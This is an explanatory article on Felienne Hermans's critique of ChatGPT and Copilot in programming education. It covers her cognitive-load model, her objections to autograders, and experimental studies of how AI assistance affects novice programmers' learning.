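# Felienne Hermans's case against ChatGPT and Copilot in programming education

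## Who Felienne Hermans is and how her view of AI tools changed

Felienne Hermans is a Dutch computer scientist and professor of computer science education at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. Programmers know her for *The Programmer's Brain*, a 2021 book on how people read, learn and remember code, and teachers know her for Hedy, a programming language for children. She also criticizes the use of artificial intelligence in the classroom, mainly large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that produce text or code on request. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code in a programmer's editor, both run on LLMs.

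ChatGPT and Copilot can each do most of the exercises in a first programming course, so a student can paste in the assignment and hand in working code without writing any of it. Hermans argues that beginners who work this way learn less, and that schools and universities adopted the tools without first asking what they wanted them for. In the first months of ChatGPT, she had expected some good to come of it, at least for the way teachers set exercises.

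### Spreadsheets, Hedy and the classroom

Hermans wrote her PhD dissertation on spreadsheets. Many people build elaborate calculations in them without thinking of themselves as programmers, and she adapted software engineering methods to help them, as Kamburjan (2024) recounts when introducing an interview with her in *Training or Education?*. After the dissertation she turned to programming education and took a job at Lyceum Kralingen, a Rotterdam secondary school where computer science is compulsory. She told Verhoeven, who interviewed her for a magazine in 2023, that the existing programming languages were too complicated for her pupils, so she built a simpler one.

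That language was Hedy, which she launched in 2020. It gradually introduces syntax, the rules for writing valid code. A child's first program can print a sentence without the brackets and quotation marks that the professional language Python requires, and later levels add them. Hedy is free, and users abroad soon began translating it into their own languages. Hermans told Verhoeven that it was available in 47 languages. Children had written almost two million Hedy programs by the end of 2025, according to the software conference DDD Europe (2025), which was announcing her as a speaker.

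At the VU she heads a research group on programming education and helps to train future computer science teachers. She has also continued to teach at school level throughout. According to the biography published with the abstract of her 2026 DDD Europe talk, *AI made me doubt everything about programming*, she teaches one day a week at the Open Schoolgemeenschap Bijlmer in Amsterdam. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe she described herself as an "involuntary ethnographer of computer science". She disputes the common belief among programmers that learning to program has to be painful.

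Hermans's complaint about computer science education is older than her complaint about AI and helps to explain it. She told Kamburjan that computer science departments have never agreed on whether they are educating scientists or programmers. She also drew on the Dutch philosopher of education Gert Biesta, who holds that education gives people skills, brings them into a community and lets each become a person in their own right. In her judgement, computer science programmes do a bit of the first two and very little of the third. She added that secondary school pupils want to know why they are learning something, while university students are more patient, and that she finds the pupils' demand healthy. The same interest in purpose leads her to ask what new tools are for, and she now puts that question to her employer, VU Amsterdam, as a member of its joint taskforce on AI in education with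 the University of Amsterdam. According to the university's undated profile, *Felienne Hermans on human-centred education in the age of AI*, she wants teachers to ask whether they want AI at all before they accept it as a solution.

In the same profile, Hermans recalls with some amusement that for years she told people everyone should learn to program and understand algorithms, and they told her it was unnecessary. When ChatGPT arrived, she says, everybody suddenly agreed, but they wanted students to learn so that they could use AI, whereas she had meant that people should be able to make things themselves.

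### The model of memory in *The Programmer's Brain*

Hermans explained the book on the podcast SE Radio. She told the host, Jeff Doolittle, that programmers have no special kind of brain and use the same memory as someone following directions to a restaurant or reading a hard article about biology. The book's model has three parts. Long-term memory stores facts and skills, including the syntax and code patterns a programmer knows. Short-term memory briefly holds about five or six items that have just come in through the senses. Working memory, which is also small and short-lived, is where a person combines information while thinking.

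A few lines of Python make the difference between readers visible:

```
prices = [4, 12, 20]
total = 0
for price in prices:
    if price > 10:
        total = total + price
```

An experienced programmer glances at this and sees that it adds up the prices above ten. She has seen the pattern hundreds of times: set a total to zero, go through a list, and add what qualifies. She recalls the whole loop from long-term memory as a single chunk, a group of items that prior knowledge lets a person treat as one. Only the numbers are new to her, so she can say "32" almost at once.

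The words in the loop are all ordinary English, but they don't help someone learning to program for the first time very much. The novice may wonder where `price` comes from, when the line above mentions only `prices`, and whether the spaces at the start of a line matter. The last line looks like an equation, but a false one. To find the answer, the novice has to remember that the equals sign means "store this", that the total is now 0, that the current price is 4, that 4 fails the condition, and that a failed condition means skipping the line below. Then the price becomes 12 and the total changes, and then the price becomes 20. Most beginners forget one of these things along the way and start again from the top.

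Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory. Hermans distinguished two kinds on SE Radio. Intrinsic load comes from the problem itself. For example, keeping databases on several continents consistent is hard in any language. Extraneous load comes from things around the problem that the reader doesn't know, so it differs from person to person. A Python programmer might shorten the loop above to `sum([p for p in prices if p > 10])`, using a list comprehension. That programmer finds the short version easier, but a colleague who comes from Java has to work out the unfamiliar word order as well as the sum. Hermans's remedy, which she calls cognitive refactoring, is to let such a colleague temporarily rewrite the comprehensions as ordinary loops, in a private copy of the code, until the unfamiliar form has become familiar.

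Prior knowledge can also mislead. When Hermans moved from C# to Python, she expected classes to behave the same way, but they did not, and her programs crashed. Psychologists call this negative transfer. It affects people who already program more than novices, who have little to transfer.

Hermans says the brain relies on long-term memory because recognising something takes less effort than reading it character by character. As an example, she said the first chapter of her book misprinted the word "main", the name of the method where many programs start. Some 2,000 people had bought the book, and about ten had written to her about the error. The anecdote fits her model but is weak evidence for it, since plenty of readers notice a misprint and never write to the author. The model rests on the general psychology of memory, which the book applies to code.

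The book came out a year before ChatGPT. Its model describes people who read and write code themselves, so using it to judge LLMs requires a further claim about what students do, or stop doing, when a tool writes code for them.

### Her statements on AI, 2022 to 2026

Most of what Hermans has said about AI and education is in short forms: blog posts, radio and newspaper columns, talks, interviews, and a weekly newsletter. In a typical issue, Hermans (2025), in *AI in Education, Research, and Women's Day!*, moved within a few pages from OpenAI's grants to American universities to a Spanish study of plagiarism, and closed with a film tip. These pieces give the quick reactions of an experienced teacher who reads a lot of research, and they show what she thought in a given week more than a worked-out theory. They also concern LLMs in general. Hermans mentions Copilot only in passing, in a footnote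 of 5 June 2024, so readers have to infer her view of it from what she writes about other tools.

Hermans first reacted to ChatGPT in a blog post she wrote on a train to Groningen. The post dates from between the end of November 2022 and the summer of 2023, because it mentions a panel "last summer" that she elsewhere places in 2022. It is probably from the earlier part of that period, since she still writes of GPT-3. On the panel, she had attacked autograders, software that automatically marks students' programs by running tests on them. In the post, she predicted that a chatbot would soon make the exercises used with autograders pointless, because students could request code that reverses a string with one click. She called this "in principle, a good thing for education", because teachers would have to rethink the belief that students get better at coding by doing more coding.

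Her hope was limited. She expected the model to produce plausible-looking nonsense, and she wanted students to practise reading code critically so that they could cope with it. She was most excited about an AI tool for teachers that would take a program and generate questions about it, such as how often a certain line runs for a given input. She did not suggest that beginners should let the model write their programs.

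She was already wary of AI more broadly. In the 2023 interview with Verhoeven, she worried less about robots taking over the world than about people losing the ability to think for themselves and talk to one another. She wanted everyone to learn the basics of programming, partly so they could decide which technologies to reject. In a column for the Dutch radio station BNR on 20 September 2023, she mocked predictions that AI would wipe out humanity. She complained that they distracted from harms that were already happening, such as the internet filling up with unreliable text.

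In the autumn of 2023, Hermans still had no objection in principle to using AI to write code. In another BNR column from about the same weeks, on automatic translation, she said AI was acceptable where the user can check the result, and gave computer programs as one example. She said she sometimes used AI herself to translate her blog posts into English, a language she knows well enough to correct the output. The remark about programs takes up only a couple of sentences, and she was addressing radio listeners who might use such software at work, so it can't easily be read as advice for a beginners' course.

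By the following summer she had turned against the tools, and she published three posts criticizing them, on 29 May, 3 June and 5 June 2024. In the first, *Why so fatalistic about AI?*, she responded to teachers who saw no point in forbidding what they could not check, arguing that schools have long kept calculators away from young children even though adults use them all the time. Hermans has recalled that she once felt "some level of optimism" about LLMs, which is the nearest she comes to describing the change herself. Her posts do not tie it to any single event.

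In February 2025, after her view of AI tools had changed, Hermans wrote that she had "nothing against AI per se". She approved of people training a model on their own voice, text or images and using it as they please, because they take nothing from anyone else and probably don't become dumber. In her view, commercial chatbots do take from others, and she suspects that they also make their users dumber. By then she was crediting a translator by name under several of her English posts.

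Hermans rejected generative AI most plainly a year later, on 31 March 2026, in a VU interview published in English as *Technology influences us, while we think we think ourselves* (de Jong, 2026). She said that she does not use it and that nobody should want it in places like education or healthcare, where precision and humanity matter so much. "Enough of that misery", she said. She does not expect AI to disappear. When people tell her that everyone must learn to relate to it, she replies that not using something is also a way of relating to it.

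She also told de Jong, in answer to a question about authenticity, that she had changed her mind since ChatGPT appeared. Whether a text is "real" now interests her much less than what AI does to the people who use it. Although she was not talking about coding tools, the remark fits the rest of the sequence. In the winter of 2022–23 she was mostly thinking about whether exercises were worth keeping. By 2026 she was thinking about the student, who skips something important when a machine does the work. Her book *Vierkante Ogen* ("Square Eyes"), published in October 2026, goes further in this direction. Hermans (2026) explained in *AI in week 43* that its main subject is how programmers look at the world and what power their small decisions give them over everyone else.

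A week after that newsletter, in *AI in week 44*, Hermans (2026) was unexpectedly cheerful about how schools had responded to nearly four years of ChatGPT. She reported that teachers around her understood that graded homework no longer proves anything, and had replaced long written assignments with oral exams, on-site tests and presentations. She wanted less technology in education, so that students first learn to manage on their own. But she also warmly praised a statement from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that teachers should first decide a lesson's purpose and then use AI where it helps. This position was softer than the one she took in March, and she did not comment on the difference.

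Hermans had at first hoped that LLMs would force teachers to abandon bad assignments. By her account in the newsletter, something like this has happened, but her examples are essays and school projects, and she does not mention the autograders she originally complained about.

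## Cognitive load and the separate skills in a programming exercise

Hermans's argument about beginners starts with the exercises that teachers set, and LLMs come into it late. Hermans (2024), in *Why to use LLMs in computer science education?*, wrote out at length what she could not fit into seven minutes on a symposium panel. Together with her post on autograders from the first months of ChatGPT, it gives an argument with five premises:

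1. A typical exercise asks a student to make a plan, choose programming concepts to carry it out, and write them in correct syntax.
2. Planning and choosing concepts draw mainly on working memory, and writing syntax draws mainly on long-term memory.
3. Courses grade only the finished program, so a student with a good plan and weak syntax looks the same as a student with no plan.
4. Doing everything at once takes up so much working memory that little is left for storing what the exercise should teach.
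5. Students therefore look for help, now from LLMs, and learn even less.

### From a plan to a program

Hermans's example is an exercise to find the longest run of neighbouring letters in a word that are in alphabetical order. In "cabinets" the answer is "abin". The run ends there because the next letter, e, comes before n.

Most people can find this by eye, but the student has to explain how. One workable plan is to go through the word from left to right, keeping track of the current run and the longest run so far. If the next letter continues the current run, the student adds it to that run. Otherwise, the letter starts a new run. Whenever the current run becomes longer than the longest so far, the student records it as the new longest. This plan involves no Python, and a student could carry it out with pencil and paper.

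Then she chooses concepts. She needs a loop, a condition that compares two letters, and variables for the two runs. The choice of loop is less obvious. A Python `for` loop gives her one letter at a time, but her plan compares each letter with its neighbour. Hermans notes in a footnote that a student might realise this only while writing the code, and then switch to a `while` loop. She adds that people go back and forth like this all the time, so the neat order of the steps is a simplification.

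Finally, the student writes the program:

```
word = "cabinets"
current = word[0]
best = current
i = 1
while i < len(word):
    if word[i] >= word[i - 1]:
        current = current + word[i]
    else:
        current = word[i]
    if len(current) > len(best):
        best = current
    i = i + 1
print(best)
```

The plan does not prepare her for much of this. Python counts letters from 0, some lines end in a colon, and `=` and `>=` mean different things. Spaces matter too. If she indents `i = i + 1` by four more spaces, it runs only when the condition above it is true, so the program never gets past the second letter and runs forever.

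Hermans claims that students use working memory when they plan a solution and choose concepts, because they have to hold the solution in mind and weigh options. When they write the code, she says, they mainly have to remember the right syntax. She presents this as a belief grounded in cognitive science and cites no experiment for it. It fairly describes students who already know some Python. Complete novices have little syntax in long-term memory, so they also need working memory to look it up or reason it out.

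Planning also gets easier with stored knowledge. "Keep the best one so far" is also how a program finds the highest price in a list, and a programmer who has often used the pattern doesn't have to invent it again. The stored patterns that let experts read code at a glance also help them write it, as the software consultancy INNOQ (2025) notes in its summary of *The Programmer's Brain*. On a combined reading of the book and the blog post, the division between the two kinds of memory is a matter of degree and shifts as people learn. The rest of the argument still holds, because it only requires planning and syntax to be different skills, so that a student can have one without the other.

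### Grading only the finished program

Hermans thinks this is common. Some students can explain clearly how to solve a problem but can't put the explanation into code. Others can write working programs but have no idea how to start on this problem. In the earlier post, Hermans argued that the two groups need radically different help, but that autograders and some teachers treat them alike. For example, a student who misplaced an indent and a student who never had a plan both fail every test.

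An autograder works in two stages. It first tries to compile or run the code, and if that fails, the student gets the compiler's error message. Teachers have no control over these messages, which at best suit professional programmers. For example, a missing bracket can produce "unexpected end of file". If the code does run, the autograder tries it on several inputs and compares the output with the right answers. Teachers usually hide some of these tests so that students can't write a program that just lists the expected answers. As a result, a student may learn only that three out of four tests passed.

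The substring program could easily fail in this way. Suppose a hidden test uses "Cabinets" and the teacher wants the program to ignore capitals. Python ranks capital letters before small ones, so it treats "Ca" as alphabetical and the program prints "Cabin". The student sees that a test failed but not which word caused it, so she can't tell whether her plan is wrong or she forgot about capitals. When the answer is a sentence, it must also match exactly, so a missing full stop counts as a failure.

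Hermans admits she saw no problem with autograders when she first encountered one in an introductory university course, after eight years of programming. She became sceptical as a teacher, and was fully convinced that autograders were a problem when two of her secondary school pupils took a university course online under her supervision. They complained that the tests had run for ten minutes only to fail on one missing space. She thought the pupils were mostly learning that programming is unreasonably hard.

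Hermans also thinks autograders prevent students from learning to debug. Programmers normally track down a mistake by reproducing it and watching what the program does, but students can't reproduce a failure if they can't see the input that caused it. Her pupils also tended to write their code directly in the browser, where they had no debugger. Hermans could suggest inputs to try, such as an empty string or a negative number, but she noticed how much she was relying on her own experience.

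Hermans writes that after such a struggle, students don't want to look back at what they did, and that solving the problem has left them no capacity for storing lessons in long-term memory. She is applying the theory as an experienced teacher and offers no measurements. If students really keep almost nothing from the usual exercises, they have little to lose when ChatGPT does the exercises for them, and it is hard to see how they could then learn "even less". Her conclusion about LLMs needs a milder version of this claim, in which students who write programs under strain do learn something, but inefficiently.

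### Practising one skill at a time

Hermans wants teachers to split the exercise up. They could hand out twenty problems and ask only for a plan in words. Students would then practise turning plans into lists of concepts, and those lists into code, before doing everything together. She points out that maths teachers already let pupils practise skills in isolation, and that language teachers treat vocabulary and grammar separately. She says programming teachers explain and grade syntax while insisting that the course is not about syntax, and that they never explain how to make a plan or judge one.

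A multiple-choice question on the substring problem might offer several plans, including a wrong one that sorts all the letters of the word and another that stops at the first letter out of order. For "cabinets", sorting gives "abceinst" and stopping early gives "c", so a teacher can tell from a student's choice what the student has misunderstood. Hermans recommends multiple choice for this reason and has never understood why so many people hate it.

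She also recommends Parsons problems, in which students put given lines of code into the right order. A student given the lines of the substring program has to think about what belongs inside the loop but doesn't have to remember how to write it. Hermans says research has found that students' results on these problems correlate well with their results on open programming exercises. Teachers can also ask questions about a finished program, such as how often the line `current = word[i]` runs for "cabinets". It runs three times, at a, e and s, and a student has to follow the loop to work this out.

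Free projects combine all the skills, but the student picks the problem. Hermans asked a class of seventh-graders to build anything they liked with three variables and five conditionals, and they made things like interactive stories and restaurant apps. She reports that no one cheated. Software can do part of the marking by checking that the required concepts are present.

Hermans's first answer to how to mark the plans that students write in plain language is multiple choice again. She allows that "maybe there even LLMs would make sense", since the task is to process natural language, but adds that there are other reasons not to use them.

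A chatbot can do most of these exercises too. Hermans accepts that students could still cheat on a Parsons problem, but expects them to do so less because they can see that they won't be stuck for hours. Her experience with her seventh-graders is encouraging, but they are one class with a teacher who cares a great deal about the issue.

### Letting a tool supply the syntax

A Copilot supporter could accept nearly all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. If syntax gets in the way of students with good plans, a tool that supplies the syntax should free them to think. Hermans herself once hoped LLMs would put an end to syntax-heavy exercises.

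A study of young beginners provides some evidence for this. Kazemitabaar et al. (2023) gave 69 novices aged 10 to 17 a series of 45 Python tasks and let half of the novices use Codex, an early code generator from OpenAI. The learners with Codex scored 1.8 times as high as the others when writing code, and did no worse when they then had to modify code by hand.

INNOQ's *Understanding AI Coding Patterns Through Cognitive Load Theory* makes the case in more detail and discusses an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which engineers had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Two participants let the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the result. They averaged 86% on a quiz, compared with 67% for the group without AI. INNOQ attributes this to their spending almost all their time on understanding, because the AI did the rest. But two people is a very small sample,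 and INNOQ warns against applying the result to beginners because everyone in the experiment already knew Python.

Whether the idea works for novices depends on the kind of load the tool removes. The intrinsic and extraneous load that Hermans described on SE Radio are two of the three kinds in educational psychologist John Sweller's cognitive load theory. The third is germane load, which Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, define as the effort through which a learner builds lasting knowledge. In the substring exercise, intrinsic load includes remembering the longest run while building another. Puzzling over "unexpected end of file" is extraneous load, because the difficulty comes from the message's wording rather than the problem. A student who notices that the same method would find the highest price in a list is doing germane work. All three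 kinds of load compete for the same working memory, so reducing extraneous load should leave more room for learning.

Syntax can be either extraneous or intrinsic load. For engineers who know Python, a new library's notation mostly gets in the way of learning its ideas, but for a novice in a Python course, notation is part of the material. In *Fast and Forgettable*, Gardella, Prather and colleagues (2026) accept that AI saves programmers a lot of effort with syntax, but argue that if it removes the intrinsic load of an activity, nothing remains to make the student grow. Hermans's separate exercises avoid this problem. A student who only has to write a plan in words doesn't have to deal with syntax, so she doesn't need a tool to remove it.

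The case for the tool also assumes that a student has a plan and asks only for the code, but she can paste in the whole assignment and get both. Gardella and colleagues confirmed that Copilot's chat could solve each of their eight tasks this way. They had told participants to balance productivity with understanding, and had led them to expect a bonus for doing both well. One participant described comparing strategies with a human partner before they wrote anything, but with Copilot "didn't even think about the task" and pasted in the instructions.

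### What happened when the load fell

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) tested the idea on a larger scale. In *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), three groups of students worked on the same exercise. One group could use ChatGPT freely, another had the university's own AI tutor, Iris, and the control group had only ordinary web resources. Iris can read a student's code and test results. According to TUM's *An AI-driven virtual tutor for computer science education*, it gives hints, asks guiding questions, explains concepts or shows a similar example, and checks each reply to make sure it doesn't give away the solution.

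The students were taking a first programming course, and the researchers assigned them to the groups at random. They had 90 minutes to write a program that adds up numbers in several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. TUM's *Study Results* gives these averages:

| Group | Students | Exercise score | Frustration | Intrinsic motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88 | 72% | 3.13 | 2.64 |
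| Iris | 91 | 58% | 3.21 | 2.82 |
| No AI | 96 | 30% | 4.09 | 2.42 |

Both AI groups also reported lower cognitive load than the control group. The students took a knowledge test before and after the exercise, and all three groups improved, with no significant difference between them. There was no significant difference in code comprehension either.

These results fit poorly with both the view that cognitive load is the main obstacle and Hermans's claim that students with LLMs learn even less. The tests did not show that students with less load learned more, or that the ChatGPT group learned less. Iris, which withheld the solution, did no better than ChatGPT on learning, although it was the only tool that significantly raised motivation.

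One session is limited evidence, and the researchers did not test the students again later. Their quality filters also reduced the sample from 452 to 275, and a difference may exist even if it is not statistically significant. TUM's own summary warns of a "comfort trap", because students found ChatGPT easier and more helpful than Iris without learning more from it. But it overstates the result by adding that the smooth progress hides "less learning", which the test results don't show.

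An earlier and much smaller study, *Performance, Workload, Emotion, and Self-Efficacy of Novice Programmers Using AI Code Generation* (Gardella, Pettit and Riggs, 2024), looked at how hard beginners feel they are working when they program with Copilot and when they program alone. Gardella presented the work at a seminar of the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British charity for computing education, whose *Does AI-assisted coding boost novice programmers' skills* describes the design. Seventeen undergraduates from an introductory course, most of them first-time programmers, each did short Python tasks both with Copilot and alone. With Copilot they performed better and reported less mental workload and effort, but their mood changed little. Gardella and colleagues later reused some of the tasks and gave the earlier study's average times as about 10 minutes with Copilot and 25 minutes alone. The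 2024 study covered performance, workload, emotion and confidence, but did not test learning.

In the 2026 study, the alternative to Copilot was a human partner, and the drop in workload was large. The 22 novice or intermediate Python programmers rated mental demand at about 43 out of 100 with another student and about 20 with Copilot. Their effort ratings fell from about 45 to 22. Frustration was low in both cases.

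None of these ratings separates the kinds of load. A student who reports less effort may have been spared a cryptic error message, or may have skipped thinking about the problem. A study by Bergh and Vassar offers a clue about which happened. They gave 55 computer science students half an hour for three tasks in C, using either ChatGPT or a web search without AI. Nearly all the students had a year or less of experience in C. The groups reported similar effort on the first task. On the later tasks, reported effort rose by over a point more on a nine-point scale among the students without AI, but the groups did not differ significantly in how difficult they thought the tasks had become.

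The students with ChatGPT spent about 16 minutes on the tasks, and the others 24. The ChatGPT students could have used the spare minutes to question the code, like the two engineers in Anthropic's experiment, but on average they seem to have used the help to finish early, and they remembered less of the work afterwards. The researchers also measured pupil size and heart rate, but lost too much of the data to learn much from it.

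Only the last of Hermans's five premises is about LLMs. The other four concern course design, which she was criticizing before ChatGPT came out. None of these experiments tests her remedy of practising one skill at a time, because none compares such exercises with whole ones. They do bear on her claim that students learn even less with LLMs, which the Munich experiment does not support, at least over 90 minutes. That experiment does support her complaint about grading. The ChatGPT group's programs scored more than twice as high as those of the group without AI, but the ChatGPT group showed no more knowledge on the test. A teacher who saw only the programs would have badly misjudged what the students had learned.

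## Practice and understanding when a tool writes the code

Students who hand in a program written by a chatbot may miss the practice of writing it and may be unable to tell whether it is any good. Hermans has made both arguments, but mostly about arithmetic, essays and facts in general, so applying them to code takes some care.

### Doing the steps yourself

In *Why so fatalistic about AI?*, Hermans points out that children still learn their multiplication tables, although machines can multiply for them. Teachers insist on it despite the children's complaints, because "the whole tower of math skills leans on that". A pupil who has to work out 7 × 8 on her fingers loses her place in the long division she needed it for. The closest equivalent in programming is probably a stock of small patterns, such as setting a total to zero and adding to it in a loop.

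A calculator does only one step, and the pupil still has to decide what to multiply. ChatGPT can do the whole assignment, so if anything the calculator comparison understates Hermans's worry. But schools give older pupils calculators, so the comparison supports keeping LLMs away from beginners at first, but not the complete rejection she had reached by 2026. In *Why Your Students Still Need to Learn to Program (Even with AI)*, written for the British teachers' network Computing at School, Peters (2026) draws a different lesson from calculators, which is that the tool's effect depends on how teachers design the task.

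Hermans told de Jong in 2026 that she sets essays to find out what her students think, not to get good essays, which she can read in *The New Yorker*. She also believes students gain confidence by finishing something they thought they couldn't do. The argument about confidence applies easily to programming exercises, since nobody needs the finished program for its own sake if all it does is find "abin" in "cabinets". Her interest in what students think applies less well, because correct solutions to a small exercise look much alike and a teacher can learn little from them about the people who wrote them.

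Hermans argued for memorising syntax before ChatGPT was released. On SE Radio, she said that two minutes of practice a day for a month would save a lot of time for programmers who say they can always google it, and she recommended flashcards. She relied on what psychologists call retrieval practice, in which trying to remember something strengthens the memory, even if you fail and have to look it up. A student who wonders whether a `for` line ends in a colon, guesses, and then checks should remember the colon better than one who checks immediately. Hermans also suggested covering a piece of code with your hand and trying to reproduce it, to see which chunks you already know.

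If she is right, a tool like Copilot is worse for memory than a search engine, because it can finish the line before the student has tried to recall anything. This is an inference from her earlier work, and she has not tested it. The same reasoning supports short drills rather than making beginners struggle through whole programs. On the podcast she warned against embracing struggle too much, since people who are struggling may have a problem that someone could fix. Her wish for students to know syntax by heart is therefore consistent with her dislike of assignments that punish them for a missing bracket.

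### Knowing enough to check

Students often tell Hermans that they want to learn to work with AI. In a VU Amsterdam profile, she says the best preparation she can think of is to first give them as much factual knowledge as possible, because people who know the facts can recognise and correct a chatbot's mistakes.

In her 2023 BNR column on automatic translation, Hermans passed on a rule of thumb from the American programmer Hillel Wayne. Wayne's law, as she calls it, is that you should use AI when it is hard to come up with an answer yourself but you can verify the one you get. Ideas for an advertisement qualify because you can throw out the bad ones, but a translation into a language you can't read doesn't, because you become responsible for a text you don't understand. She counted computer programs among the safe cases, reasoning that code that doesn't work won't run.

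This is true of some mistakes. Python won't run a program with a missing bracket. But suppose a student asks for a program that finds the longest alphabetical run in a word, and gets this:

```
word = "cabinets"
current = word[0]
best = current
for i in range(1, len(word)):
    if word[i] >= word[i - 1]:
        current = current + word[i]
    else:
        if len(current) > len(best):
            best = current
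        current = word[i]
print(best)
```

The program runs and correctly prints "abin". Given the word "almost", it prints "a", although all six letters are in alphabetical order. It compares the current run of letters with the best one only when it reaches a letter that is out of order, and "almost" has no such letter.

An experienced programmer might spot this, or would at least try a few awkward words. A novice who sees "abin" has no particular reason to keep looking. Python is still a foreign language to her, so the program fails Wayne's rule for the same reason the translation does. Hermans did not discuss novices in the column.

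Facts alone would not help the student much either, because checking code is a skill that takes practice. She could know what every line means and still miss the mistake. To find it, she has to trace the loop using a word she thinks of herself.

Hermans has wanted beginners to practise reading code since her first post about ChatGPT, and in June 2024 she was still "excited to change introductory programming to be less about programming". This complicates her argument from practice. If beginners should write less code anyway, they lose less when a tool writes some of it, and they could use the generated programs as reading material. But a student who pastes in the assignment and hands in the result practises neither reading nor writing.

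### What learners could do without the tool

The two careful engineers whom INNOQ singled out took part in a randomised trial at Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). Shen and Tamkin gave 52 people two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone was told to work fast, had up to 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

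According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is large, at about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The groups differed most on questions about debugging and least on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin expected this, since both groups read code during the tasks but the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. This counts against the idea that learners can let a tool write the code and concentrate on checking it, because finding faults is the part of checking that suffered most.

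INNOQ's warning against applying the results to beginners holds for the whole trial, since more than half of the participants had been coding for seven years or longer. The trial also doesn't test Hermans's advice on syntax, because Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of the quiz. They think a search or an AI query can easily fix syntax errors.

In one of their pilot studies, with 20 people, several participants without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, such as how to format a string. They used Python regularly but had evidently never memorised the basics, much like the programmers Hermans described on the podcast. Only 60% of the group without AI finished both tasks in time, compared with 90% of the group with AI, but the group without AI still did far better on the quiz. The researchers added syntax hints for the main trial.

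Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six small groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
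| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The seven participants who asked only about concepts did about as well as the people without AI. Those who kept asking the assistant to find their mistakes scored lowest and were also the slowest. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask good questions may do well on quizzes anyway. Each group also had only two to seven people, so the table is more useful for forming hypotheses than for drawing conclusions.

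Beginners don't seem to ask many good questions. Rahe and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, observed 37 first-semester students at the University of Hamburg working on a Java exercise with an optional chatbot. The students had to make a given class crash by finding a flaw in it, then fix the flaw. The researchers deliberately picked a problem that the chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5, could not reliably solve. About 9% of its 80 solutions to the first part were right.

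Fourteen students did not use the chatbot. Of the 23 who did, 17 asked it outright for a solution at some point. Automatic tests showed immediately when the code failed, so checking it took no effort. Many of them then pasted the error message into the chat, received another wrong program and submitted that. Students asked the chatbot to explain a wrong answer in only two messages. Code that visibly fails is the easy case under Wayne's rule, as Hermans explained it. The students could tell that the answer was wrong, but many did not know what to do about it.

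Rahe and Maalej conclude that worries about students losing their agency are justified. But they did not test what the students remembered, and the students who avoided the chatbot may have been more confident. The experiment also dates from late 2023, and a current model would probably solve the exercise at the first attempt. That would spare students the loop of failed submissions but give them even less reason to read the code.

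Other recent trials with unaided tests had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in general, describes a supervised experiment with 211 people by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, and the people who gained were mostly those who asked for explanations. The paper also covers a set of 2026 trials with 1,222 participants in which assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions.

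Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that newer users of a practice platform work differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with AI use. The analysis rules out some other explanations but does not establish that AI caused the change.

The experiments with real beginners are older, and their results are less negative than Hermans's claim that students are now "learning even less". For *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues tested the 69 children and teenagers in the Codex experiment without the tool. A day after the training, those who had used Codex scored 61% on writing code and the others scored 63%. A week later, the scores were 59% and 50%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

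Sparing use of Codex does not explain this result, since the children submitted its code unchanged in about half of the tasks where they used it. But after every writing task they had to modify a working program without Codex, so the course still gave them regular practice. The result is evidence against the idea that beginners have to write every program themselves to learn anything. It is weaker evidence about students who let a chatbot do all their homework.

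Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, compared the homework of 113 graduate students in two Python courses with ChatGPT's solutions to the same questions. Students whose earlier answers were more like ChatGPT's did worse on later questions. For each earlier answer identical to ChatGPT's, later grades were 0.02 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Because weaker students might copy more, the researchers also used ChatGPT outages, which students can't control, and the estimated loss rose to 0.06. However, they could not see who had used ChatGPT, and a short correct program can resemble its solution by accident.

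The same researchers ran two laboratory experiments in which students with little or no Python had 45 minutes to work through a short course and then took a test without AI. In the first, with 107 students, access to ChatGPT made no significant difference. The researchers noticed that the laboratory's software had been blocking copy and paste, so they repeated the experiment with 69 students and allowed copying. The students now sent nearly twice as many messages, and the extra ones mostly asked for solutions. In 42% of those requests, the student had not yet tried the question. Students with ChatGPT finished an average of 18 of the 24 exercises, and those without it finished 14, but the ChatGPT group's test scores did not improve significantly more.

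In an exploratory analysis, Lehmann and colleagues compared ChatGPT users who had got equally far in the course. Those who had asked for more solutions did worse on the test, and those who had asked for more explanations did somewhat better. This result fits the pattern among the Anthropic participants, who were much more experienced. It also supports a narrower version of Hermans's claim about practice, that students learn less from an exercise when the tool does it for them. Access to the tool did not reduce learning on average, because some students used it differently and others made up for a shallower understanding by covering more material.

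### Which students gain

Hermans wrote in June 2024 that students with more prior knowledge get the most out of LLMs, as learning theory would predict. One possible reason, based on her book's model of memory, is that a student who can read a generated program in a few chunks has working memory left to learn from it.

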